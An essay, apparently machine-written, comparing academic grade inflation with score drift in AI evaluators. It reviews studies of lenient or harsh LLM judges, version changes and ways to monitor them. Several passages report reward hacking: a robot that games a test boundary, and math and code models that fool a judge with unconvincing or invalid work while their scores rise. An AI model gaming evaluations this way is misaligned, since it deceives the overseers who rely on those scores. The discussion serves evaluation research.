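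These differences are small, but a developer who chose by results would have kept the less accurate judge. The researchers suggest that larger judges may be more tolerant of vague scoring criteria. If so, choosing by results favored the less tolerant judge, while a college that hires by student ratings may favor the more tolerant instructor. The developer would probably have chosen the more lenient judge if success were measured by the judge's own scores, because a lenient judge makes every model look good.

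An AI evaluator's standard also usually changes in discrete steps, when someone replaces the model or edits its instructions, so in principle someone knows when and why it changed. A faculty's standard can move through thousands of small adjustments that nobody decided on. Replacing a model can also make an evaluator harsher as easily as more lenient, so the changes may partly cancel out, whereas grades rose for decades because most of the small changes went in the same direction.

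The most important objection is that training often raises scores by exploiting a specific flaw, whereas no single grade is a mistake when a faculty's standard drifts. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics project that kept a change only if it passed a series of tests. The system passed them repeatedly, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One test checked whether the robot had reached a spherical boundary, and the system learned to stop exactly on the surface. Once someone noticed this, it was obvious which scores were wrong and what to fix.

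### Three reasons a score can be too high

The notation for graders needs one more term to cover this case. For an AI evaluator, write

score = q − s(v) + h

where q is the quality of the output, s(v) is the standard of evaluator version v, and h is whatever the output gains by exploiting a flaw. The change in average scores is then

Δscore = Δq − Δs + Δh

Level bias means s(v) is too low or too high but constant. An exploited flaw raises h. Standard drift means s(v) changes gradually over successive versions. If the developer freezes the evaluator, Δs is zero, so any rise in scores must come from better work or exploited flaws.

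For example, suppose an automated auditor accepts papers that score at least 6, but rounds 5.7 up to 6. If it has always done this, it has a level bias. If the models that write the papers learn to produce work that just reaches 5.7, they are exploiting a flaw. If each new auditor learns from the previous one's rounded scores, so that the second rounds up from 5.5 and the third from 5.3, the standard is drifting. The third auditor would find this hard to detect, because papers that score 5.3 look like the ones its predecessors accepted.

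Critics of the comparison are right that an exploited flaw is not drift, but the pipeline may turn such flaws into drift. A flaw that a model exploits in one evaluator may become part of the next evaluator's standard, especially for essays or advice, where no answer key marks it as an error. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### Evaluators with a level bias

Recent studies found large errors in the level of AI evaluators' scores. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to rate how relevant passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. The models rated 45 to 67 percent of passages higher than trained human assessors did, and 5 to 12 percent lower. Their confidence was about the same whether or not their ratings were correct.

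Although the models overrated passages when they judged them individually, they could often tell which of two passages was better. Yu and colleagues showed them pairs in both orders and made them pick the more relevant passage each time. The models changed their pick when the order changed on 24 to 45 percent of pairs, but when they picked the same passage both times, they were right 85 to 93 percent of the time.

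*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports much the same for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, read the abstracts of 232 papers and rated each from 1 to 10. Its scores averaged 2.13 points above the human reviewers', and 97 percent of them fell between 6 and 8. With the acceptance threshold set at 6, it rejected only 4.3 percent of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6.

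Huang and Zhou also had the model compare papers in pairs, and converted its choices into scores with Elo, the chess rating system. This method rejected 66.4 percent of the weak papers. But it ranked the papers no better than direct rating did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.41 with human scores, compared with 0.42 for direct rating. Its advantage in rejecting weak papers came from where its scores fell on the scale, partly because Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo scores to run from 1 to 10.

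To test how well each method ranked papers, apart from where it set the cutoff, they repeated the comparison on all 11,513 submissions with scores and moved each method's cutoff so that it rejected the right share. Direct rating then agreed with the human decisions slightly better than Elo did, though neither did well (0.112 against 0.079, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's inflation was mostly a general upward shift in its ratings, which a developer could correct if she knew what share to reject.

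Direct rating also severely compressed the scores. On the smaller set, 87 of the 232 papers tied for the highest score, so a committee couldn't have used the scores to pick the best 20. Comparing papers in pairs spread the scores out more, but like Harvard's percentile rank, the resulting Elo scores can't show whether this year's papers are better than last year's.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how AI judges grade when they have less to check an answer against. Six judges from two model families graded the same answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams under three conditions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. When Lin removed the official answer too, scores rose by 0.074, and a measure of the judges' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means that who grades makes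 no difference.

When the judges had no official answers to refer to, the score differences between the models that wrote the answers also typically shrank to 68 percent of their original size. Under the same condition, the judges gave even the official answers slightly less than full marks. No people graded the exams, so the study doesn't show how generous the judges were by human standards. But the results suggest that judges become more generous and less discriminating without an official answer as an external anchor.

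AI evaluators aren't always lenient, however. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam, which is graded from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were harsher than the human graders, the harshest by an average of 189 points, while the twelfth averaged 30 points above the human scores. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would miss the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient models.

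These studies measured evaluators at a single point in time. They show that an evaluator can be far too generous or too harsh, but they can't show that its standard is changing.

### New versions of the same judge

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models from the same companies on the same essays.

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
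| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. At a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, scores would have fallen by 133 points even if students wrote just as well as before.

These changes don't look much like grade inflation. Two of the new versions were more lenient and three were harsher, and the two changes in the Sonnet series went in opposite directions. A school that hired a new examiner each year might see similar changes. Five comparisons are too few, though, to rule out a weak trend toward leniency.

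In four of the five comparisons, the judge's harshness and its agreement with human graders both changed between versions. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction, made before he collected the data, that harshness could change without agreement changing. An ordinary check against human scores therefore had some chance of revealing that the judge was different, but it wouldn't have shown whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient.

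He also found that a model can be kept frozen only as long as its owner keeps it available. One of the 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study, when its provider restricted access to older versions. It had scored all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones.

The models in the table had names, so a careful customer could have known about each change. Changes are harder to detect when a provider alters a judge without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested whether customers could detect such changes by setting aside items with human scores and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The items and the human scores never change, so the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones can shift systematically only if the judge has changed.

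Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. A developer can therefore check the running total after every score without causing extra false alarms. Li contrasts this with a common practice, repeating an ordinary significance test after each score, which raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the trials in which nothing had changed.

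Li imitated an unannounced update by replacing the judge, a Gemini model, with another that graded slightly more leniently. His monitor detected the change in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the product that the judge was scoring. When he made the judge stricter by changing its instructions, the monitor identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 trials. Li made both changes himself, so his results show that customers can catch such changes but not how often providers make them.

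### Training against a judge

Researchers have known for several years that optimization pressure, which neither a level bias nor a new version involves, can separate scores from quality. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, credits Gao and colleagues with showing this in reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. If a developer optimizes hard enough for a reward model's score, true quality first rises and then falls, while the score keeps improving.

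Two systems from 2024, Self-Rewarding Language Models and Meta-Rewarding Language Models, trained a model on its own judgments. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tested this approach against others. Over successive rounds of self-rewarding, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares its answers with another model's, fell from 26.74 to 24.01 percent. Training with a separate reward model worked better. The decline suggests that a model's own judgments can be a poor guide for training, but it doesn't show whether the model's standard moved or the model was a poor judge from the start.

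The clearest results come from tasks with right answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on grade school math problems, with rewards from a judge that could not see the correct answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the share that was correct went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

To find out whether the judge had become more lenient, the researchers froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after the first round of training. They did this for models of three sizes.

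| Parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 44% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 89% |

A frozen judge has a fixed standard, so Δs is zero here. Accuracy barely moved, so Δq is close to zero, and the rise has to come from h. The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and the judge that had been hardest to fool at first became the easiest.

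When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's pass rate hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from training against the judge rather than from the training method itself.

Scores rose here while quality stayed flat, which resembles grade inflation, but the result isn't drift, because any wrong answer is a specific error that someone can check. The result does support one part of the comparison. Chen and colleagues report that judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three judges. If the task had been essay writing, with no answer key, a developer could have seen a 94 percent pass rate and widespread agreement among judges, and concluded that the model had become excellent.

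*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) adds a case from programming. It compares a base model with two trained versions, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for high scores from a strong AI judge. When generating new answers, both trained versions produced many programs that weren't valid code, yet judge-based scores stayed high. As with the math problems, a simple mechanical check was enough to find the errors.

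### Judges that train alongside models

Drift requires an evaluator that changes, as it does in several projects from 2025 and 2026 that train the judge along with the model. Their results are more encouraging than one would expect from the comparison with schools.

In *J-Zero* (2026), one model writes tasks, another solves them and a third judges the solutions, and all three keep adapting. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside test, rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent. Most of the gain came on hard comparisons, so its judgment evidently didn't decay. But the test measures whether the judge picks the better of two answers. A judge that began scoring every answer two points higher would get the same result, so the rise in accuracy can't show whether the judge's standard for a given score stayed the same.

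*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a judge of images and text that trained for four rounds on data it had helped to generate. Its scores on two outside benchmarks improved by about 10 percent in the first round and 3 percent in each later round. The share of the generated data that it kept for training also rose, from 19 to 43 percent. A looser filter could also explain that rise, but the benchmark gains suggest that the judge had improved.

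Results were worse in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), in which a model and its reward trained together on programming problems. The model sometimes improved on problems like those it had trained on, but not on a separate benchmark, HumanEval. The researchers used only one random seed, and they caution that a gap of 2 to 4 percentage points on HumanEval could come from as few as three to seven of its 164 problems.

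*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent the kind of inheritance that would cause drift. During each stage, one frozen evaluator scores every candidate. A new evaluator can replace it at the end of the stage only by doing better on a fixed set of human or objective judgments, and the system then discards the scores that depended on the old one. The new evaluator can descend from earlier ones, but agreeing with them is not enough for it to be selected.

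Even so, one of their results shows why the choice of grader matters. Three graders, including the system's own, scored proofs of Olympiad math problems from 0 to 7. Across all three, the system's best proof writer averaged 4.33 and a human-designed rival averaged 4.07. Without the system's own grader, the two were almost level, at 4.03 and 4.08. If each grader counted equally, the system's own grader must have given the system's proof writer about 4.9 and the rival about 4.05.

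The panel scores can't show whether the system's grader is right or the proof writer has learned what this particular grader rewards. The grader might be right, since it agreed with human grades better than the other graders did on a separate test.

Iacob and colleagues also moved a standard on purpose. A reviewer from a comparison system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. In their own system, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of both kinds. It treated the two kinds equally but was strict overall, because half of the human-written papers in the set had actually been accepted. So a pipeline can pass severity from one evaluator to the next if the developer rewards it.

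None of these results isolates standard drift. That would require a series of evaluators, each built partly from the last, whose scores for the same work moved steadily in one direction without becoming more accurate. Some of the experiments built evaluators this way, but they measured whether the evaluator ranked answers correctly or whether the model improved, not how generously each evaluator scored.

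The lack of evidence may partly reflect how researchers evaluate these systems. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as self-improving. Only 60 percent tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to choose it, and only 22 percent independently checked the results of two or more complete runs. In 64 of the 90, readers can't tell from the published results whether the scores that guided training had diverged from an outside measure, so drift could have occurred in many of these studies without anyone noticing.

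### Drift among people who judge AI

The best evidence of drift in AI evaluation concerns human judges. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. Ratings of AI-generated ideas rose by 0.29 points between waves, but the rating of a human-written idea shown in both waves rose by 0.44 points. Corrected for this drift, the change in the AI ideas' ratings was −0.16 points, with a margin of error that includes a moderate gain or loss. The correction depends on a single repeated idea, so the size of the drift is uncertain.

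A larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), found drift in the opposite direction. It covers votes by people who compared answers from two models and could choose "both are bad". The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly over time for 17 of 18 frozen models, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that 17 of them were getting worse, although none had changed.

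The researchers then subtracted the monthly change they found among other frozen models. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise. Most of the shift was therefore common to all the models, as expected if the voters' shared standard had moved.

This resembles the apparent drift in grading standards, except that the voters became stricter. Students' work did not clearly improve as grades rose, but AI models have improved a great deal, and people used to better answers may expect more. An AI evaluator trained on the later votes would presumably be stricter than one trained on the earlier votes. Returning to human judgment can stop evaluators from picking up one another's habits, but they will still pick up any drift in the standards of the people they learn from.

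## What the precedent predicts for AI evaluators and how to test it

If scores are rising because the work is better, they should rise even under an unchanged standard. If incentives or norms are the cause, the standard itself should change. Average scores can't distinguish these cases in AI any better than in schools, but a developer who keeps old outputs and old evaluators can have last year's evaluator score this year's work.

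### Rescoring old work

Suppose an evaluator gave one model's essays an average of 6.0 last year, and a new evaluator gives a new model's essays an average of 7.2 this year. To find out how much of the 1.2-point rise comes from better writing, the developer can have each evaluator score both sets of essays.

| | Old essays | New essays |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| New evaluator | 6.8 | 7.2 |

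The old evaluator applies the same standard to both sets of essays and scores the new ones 0.4 points higher, so 0.4 points of the rise come from better quality. The new evaluator scores the old essays 0.8 points higher than the old evaluator did. Those essays haven't changed, so the other 0.8 points come from a lower standard. The new evaluator also scores the new essays 0.4 points higher than the old ones, so the split is the same whichever evaluator is used to measure the change in quality.

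Now suppose the new evaluator gives the new essays 7.6, for a total rise of 1.6. By the old evaluator's scores, quality rose by 0.4, which leaves 1.2 for the standard. By the new evaluator's scores, quality rose by 0.8, which leaves 0.8 for the standard. The amount in dispute is

(7.6 − 6.8) − (6.4 − 6.0) = 0.4

The new evaluator may detect improvements that the old one misses. It may also give higher scores to the new model's style, especially if the two models were trained on similar material. Or it may use more of the scale, so that the same difference in quality produces twice the difference in score. The developer can test this last possibility by checking whether the new evaluator also doubles the spread of scores among the old essays. To distinguish between the other two, she needs an independent comparison, such as one by experts who judge old and new essays without knowing which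 is which.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* had only the first and last of the four scores. When the study repeated an earlier evaluation of a coding model, the judge's score fell from 96.67 to 93.95 percent. The judge had scored the two batches of answers in separate runs, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from the answers and how much from the judging. The paper recommends saving the answers, the judge's inputs and verdicts, the settings, and a record that identifies the exact model files.

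### Successive judges on the same material

Several recent studies have kept the work fixed and changed the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. The table gives results for 220 to 300 proposals per model, with score shifts expressed in standard deviations (SD).

| Replacement | Change in average score | Share of the top 30 percent that changed |
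|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, but possibly no change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

Some proposals would have left the top 30 percent even if the same version had scored them twice. The new versions added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to that turnover.

Gemma is a real example of the 7.6 problem. The new version scored weak proposals 0.80 SD lower than the old version did, and strong ones 0.43 SD higher. If a developer's old outputs resembled the weak proposals and her new outputs resembled the strong ones, the new judge's scores would show a much larger improvement than the old judge's, and no single correction would reconcile the two sets of scores.

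The new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although its written reasons still differed from one proposal to the next. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking more than the average score. If scores have only shifted up or down overall, a developer can recalibrate. If the ranking has changed, she has to rescore the work, and if most scores are now the same, she shouldn't use the new judge. They estimate that about 200 calls to the judges are enough to tell which of these has happened, though they set the thresholds after seeing some of their data.

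They then tried the procedure on two commercial replacements. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model. Together with the five version changes Sunkavalli measured on Brazilian essays, this makes five moves towards leniency and four towards strictness, with Gemma's direction uncertain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that upgrades didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Across two series of judges, only one step between neighboring versions, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, robustly improved accuracy.

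These results are a weak test of inherited drift, because nothing shows that each version learned to grade from the one before it. An evaluator pipeline might behave differently.

### When the old evaluator is a poor judge

The rescoring test assumes the old evaluator can judge the new essays fairly. If the developer trained the new model against that evaluator, some of the 0.4-point gain may come from exploiting its flaws. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* showed that a model can raise a judge's scores this way without getting more answers right. An old evaluator that wasn't used in training is a better choice, although it may share some of those flaws. If the questions have right answers, an answer key is better still.

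An old evaluator can also miss real improvements. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used answers from weaker and mostly older models to train judges to pick the correct one of two answers. On Olympiad-style math problems, every judge was less accurate on answers from stronger models. Retraining on the stronger models' answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did about as well on the weaker models' answers as judges trained on the weaker models' answers.

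This suggests that the new evaluator's score for the old essays (6.8) is more reliable than the old evaluator's score for the new essays (6.4). A developer who relied on the old essays alone would put the change in standard at 0.8 points, even in the ambiguous case, and attribute the other 0.8 to a change in quality. But Singh and colleagues measured how often judges picked the right answer, and a judge that does this well can still score too generously.

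*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models were less accurate at judging answers to a question when they couldn't fix a flawed answer to it themselves. An old evaluator may therefore be least reliable on questions where a new model outperforms it, which could be one reason old evaluators fall behind.

A change in standard can make a judge more accurate. *JET* compared a judge that had adapted to its task with one that used a fixed rubric, on the same records of AI programs at work. On partly completed tasks, the adapted judge's errors were about 24 percent smaller, because it corrected a tendency to give partial progress too little credit. The fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. A rescoring test would show that the adapted judge gave unfinished work higher scores, but only a comparison with the true results could show whether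 those scores were more accurate.

### When the fixed test set goes stale

If the old essays leak into training data along with their scores, a new evaluator might reproduce those scores while grading everything else more leniently, and the rescoring test would show no drift. If the essay topics leak, the new model may write better essays on those topics than on others.

Zhang and Yang found signs of such exposure. The newer Qwen model could identify 29 percent of the proposals, and the older one 12 percent. Scores shifted more on the proposals that a model recognized, but those proposals were also older and more highly rated, so recognition may not have been the cause. Developers who keep a test set private still expose it to the provider whenever they send it to a rented evaluator.

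The set also has to be large enough. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring 20 essays would usually catch four of his five version changes, but that catching the smallest, a change of 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays. Li's monitor needed 200 human-scored items to catch a subtle change of judge reliably. With 50 items, rescored less often, it caught the change in only 4 of 60 trials on each of two datasets.

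A small test set can also misstate the size of a change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than its predecessor on Zhang and Yang's 48 test proposals, but 0.73 SD stricter on their larger pool. For Gemma, the small set exaggerated the change.

Li's method also assumes that the human scores remain valid, but people's standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* showed this through a rising share of "both are bad" votes. The developer then has to decide which year's standard she wants, even if her test set is fixed.

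### What each explanation predicts

If scores are rising because the work is better, the old evaluator should score new outputs higher, the new evaluator should give old outputs about the same scores as before, and an external anchor should confirm the gain. The school precedents for this test are the reused science finals and the A-level scripts. The method transfers very well to AI because developers can store both the work and the grader. The schools' finding that better work explains little of the rise transfers badly, because AI models have improved a great deal. The better-work explanation would fail if the gain disappeared against the anchor, or if old outputs rose in score as much as new ones.

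If incentives cause the drift, the standard should fall fastest where developers select evaluators for giving high scores. If norms cause it, the standard should move even without such selection, as long as each evaluator learns from recent judgments, and it should move less as evaluators give more weight to fixed examples.

An invented example shows how to separate these two. A developer trains four candidates for each new evaluator. Their generosity varies randomly around that of the scores they learned from, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. She keeps either the most generous candidate, perhaps because it makes her models look good, or a random one. The table shows the evaluator's typical generosity after ten generations.

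| | Candidates learn from the last evaluator's scores | Candidates learn from the same human scores every time |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the most generous | up 2.1 points and still rising | up 0.2 points, with no further trend |
| She picks at random | usually within 0.6 points of the start | usually within 0.2 points of the start |

The most generous of four candidate evaluators gives scores that are, on average, about 0.2 points higher than those it learned from. If that candidate is selected each time, the increases accumulate when each generation learns from the previous one's scores. When every generation learns from the same human scores, selection adds only a constant upward bias, much as a constant incentive raises grades only once.

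If candidate evaluators learn from the last evaluator and the next one is picked from them at random, the standard drifts in no particular direction. Norms produce a steady rise in scores only if something pushes the same way each time. If training made each evaluator 0.1 points more generous than the one it learned from, the standard would fall by 1 point in ten generations, even without selection. Giving fixed human scores half the weight would limit the fall to 0.2 points. This is the A-share model with evaluators in place of instructors.

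A developer could run all four versions of this pipeline and have every evaluator score the same stored essays. The incentive explanation would fail if selecting for generosity made no difference, and the norm explanation would fail if the standard moved just as much when evaluators learned from fixed human scores.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) describes a system that might suit the versions without selection. Its judge scores questions and answers without an answer key, and an important part of the judge's reward is for output that a program can read. That reward does not directly favor generous scores. The judge could still change as its training continues, so it would be worth having each version of the judge score the same stored answers.

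Evidence from schools about incentives, such as the lower ratings students gave professors after Wellesley limited grades, applies only moderately well to AI evaluators, because the pressure has to come from the people who choose the evaluator. A company that advertises its models with scores from its own judge has a motive to choose a lenient judge, while a team looking for bugs has a motive to choose a strict one.

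The evidence about norms partly applies to AI evaluators. Occidental's instructors adjusted their grades after learning what their colleagues gave, and an evaluator trained on its predecessor's scores copies recent judgments even more directly. But an AI evaluator has no reason to feel embarrassed about being the only strict one.

The direction of drift may not transfer either. On Chatbot Arena, the site where the "both are bad" votes came from, people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, and they gain nothing by being harsh. Yet in the study, the same voters, identified by network address, increased their share of "both are bad" votes by 1.90 percentage points a month on unchanged pairs of models. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. No one has properly measured this kind of difference between generations of teachers.

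If Arena's voters were adjusting to better answers, an AI evaluator that learns what is normal from recent outputs may also become stricter. An evaluator that learns from recent scores may instead repeat the leniency of the evaluator that gave them. If a developer updates both the outputs and the scores at once, the two effects could cancel out.

### Predictions that incentives and norms share

Four other predictions follow from a falling standard, whether incentives or norms caused it.

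| Prediction | School evidence | How well it transfers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators keep agreeing while the standard moves | Grades rose for the same score on the same final, with no single grade that looked wrong | Well for evaluators with a common ancestor | Agreement falls as the standard moves |
| Scores crowd at the top | A's went from 24 to 60 percent of Harvard's grades | Well, if the scale has a maximum | Scores approach the maximum without bunching |
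| Rankings stay informative longer than absolute scores | High school grades rose with little loss of predictive power | Uncertain | The order of fixed work changes as soon as the average does |
| Publishing averages need not help | Cornell's students used published medians to find lenient courses | Weakly | Publication alone slows the drift |

The first prediction matters most because developers often use agreement as a check. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that another common check, reliability, can fail to reveal that a judge is lenient. A model marked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. Reliability, which here measures how consistently the items ranked the answers, was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for perfect marks, even though the model had given credit for 10.4 percent of the items that were missing from the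 answers.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples from one judge add little when their errors are correlated. Checking judges against old human scores can help more, because those scores don't change when the judges do. Sunkavalli's version changes showed that a judge's agreement with human scores often shifts when its standard does, so the prediction should fail more often where developers use this check.

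Crowding is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because it can also happen suddenly. The Mistral judge's scores collapsed after a single update, with no gradual decline in its standard.

Evidence is mixed on whether rankings stay the same when standards shift. Between January and August 2024, Arena voters chose "both are bad" more often for the same pairs of models, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. The voters' absolute standard had shifted without a change in their ability to rank the models, as the school evidence would predict. In Zhang and Yang's study, however, the new judges changed the order of proposals as well as the level of their scores. Rankings may last longer when a standard shifts gradually than when a developer replaces one evaluator model with another, so a test of the prediction should separate the two cases.

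The precedent of publishing average grades applies only weakly to AI evaluators, because an evaluator doesn't see other evaluators' averages unless someone includes them in its training or instructions. But developers do see them, and a list of average scores could help someone find a lenient evaluator as easily as a strict one. A list of each evaluator's scores on the same human-scored essays would be more useful, because a high average could then come only from leniency, not from better essays.

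### Forced rankings

A developer could keep scores from drifting by making the evaluator rank outputs or pass only a fixed share of them. As with university grade caps, scores then can't inflate. But if every output improves equally, the ranking and the pass rate stay the same, so neither shows the improvement.

She also has to know the right share. Huang and Zhou moved the cutoff for conference papers so that it rejected 59.5 percent, because human reviewers had scored that share below the acceptance threshold. If the next year's papers were much better, the same rule would still reject 59.5 percent of them.

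Arena shows how a moving standard can hide progress even without a quota. Based on its ratings, a typical model from August 2024 should score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, counting wins and ties. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of all votes in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last, so someone watching only that share would have concluded that the models had barely changed.

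Ranking new outputs together with old ones solves part of the problem. If 100 old essays and 100 new ones are equally good, the average essay from either group beats half of the combined set. If new essays beat old ones 78 percent of the time, the average new essay beats about 64 percent of the set and the average old one about 36 percent. This makes the new group's improvement visible, as it was when mathematicians compared A-level scripts from different decades.

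Once new essays win nearly every comparison against the old ones, further progress hardly changes the result, and the developer needs a newer reference set that overlaps with the old one. The ranking also depends on a judge that may favor the new model's style. Even a perfect ranking can't show whether the best output is good enough to use. On Arena, for example, people rejected both answers in about one vote in six.
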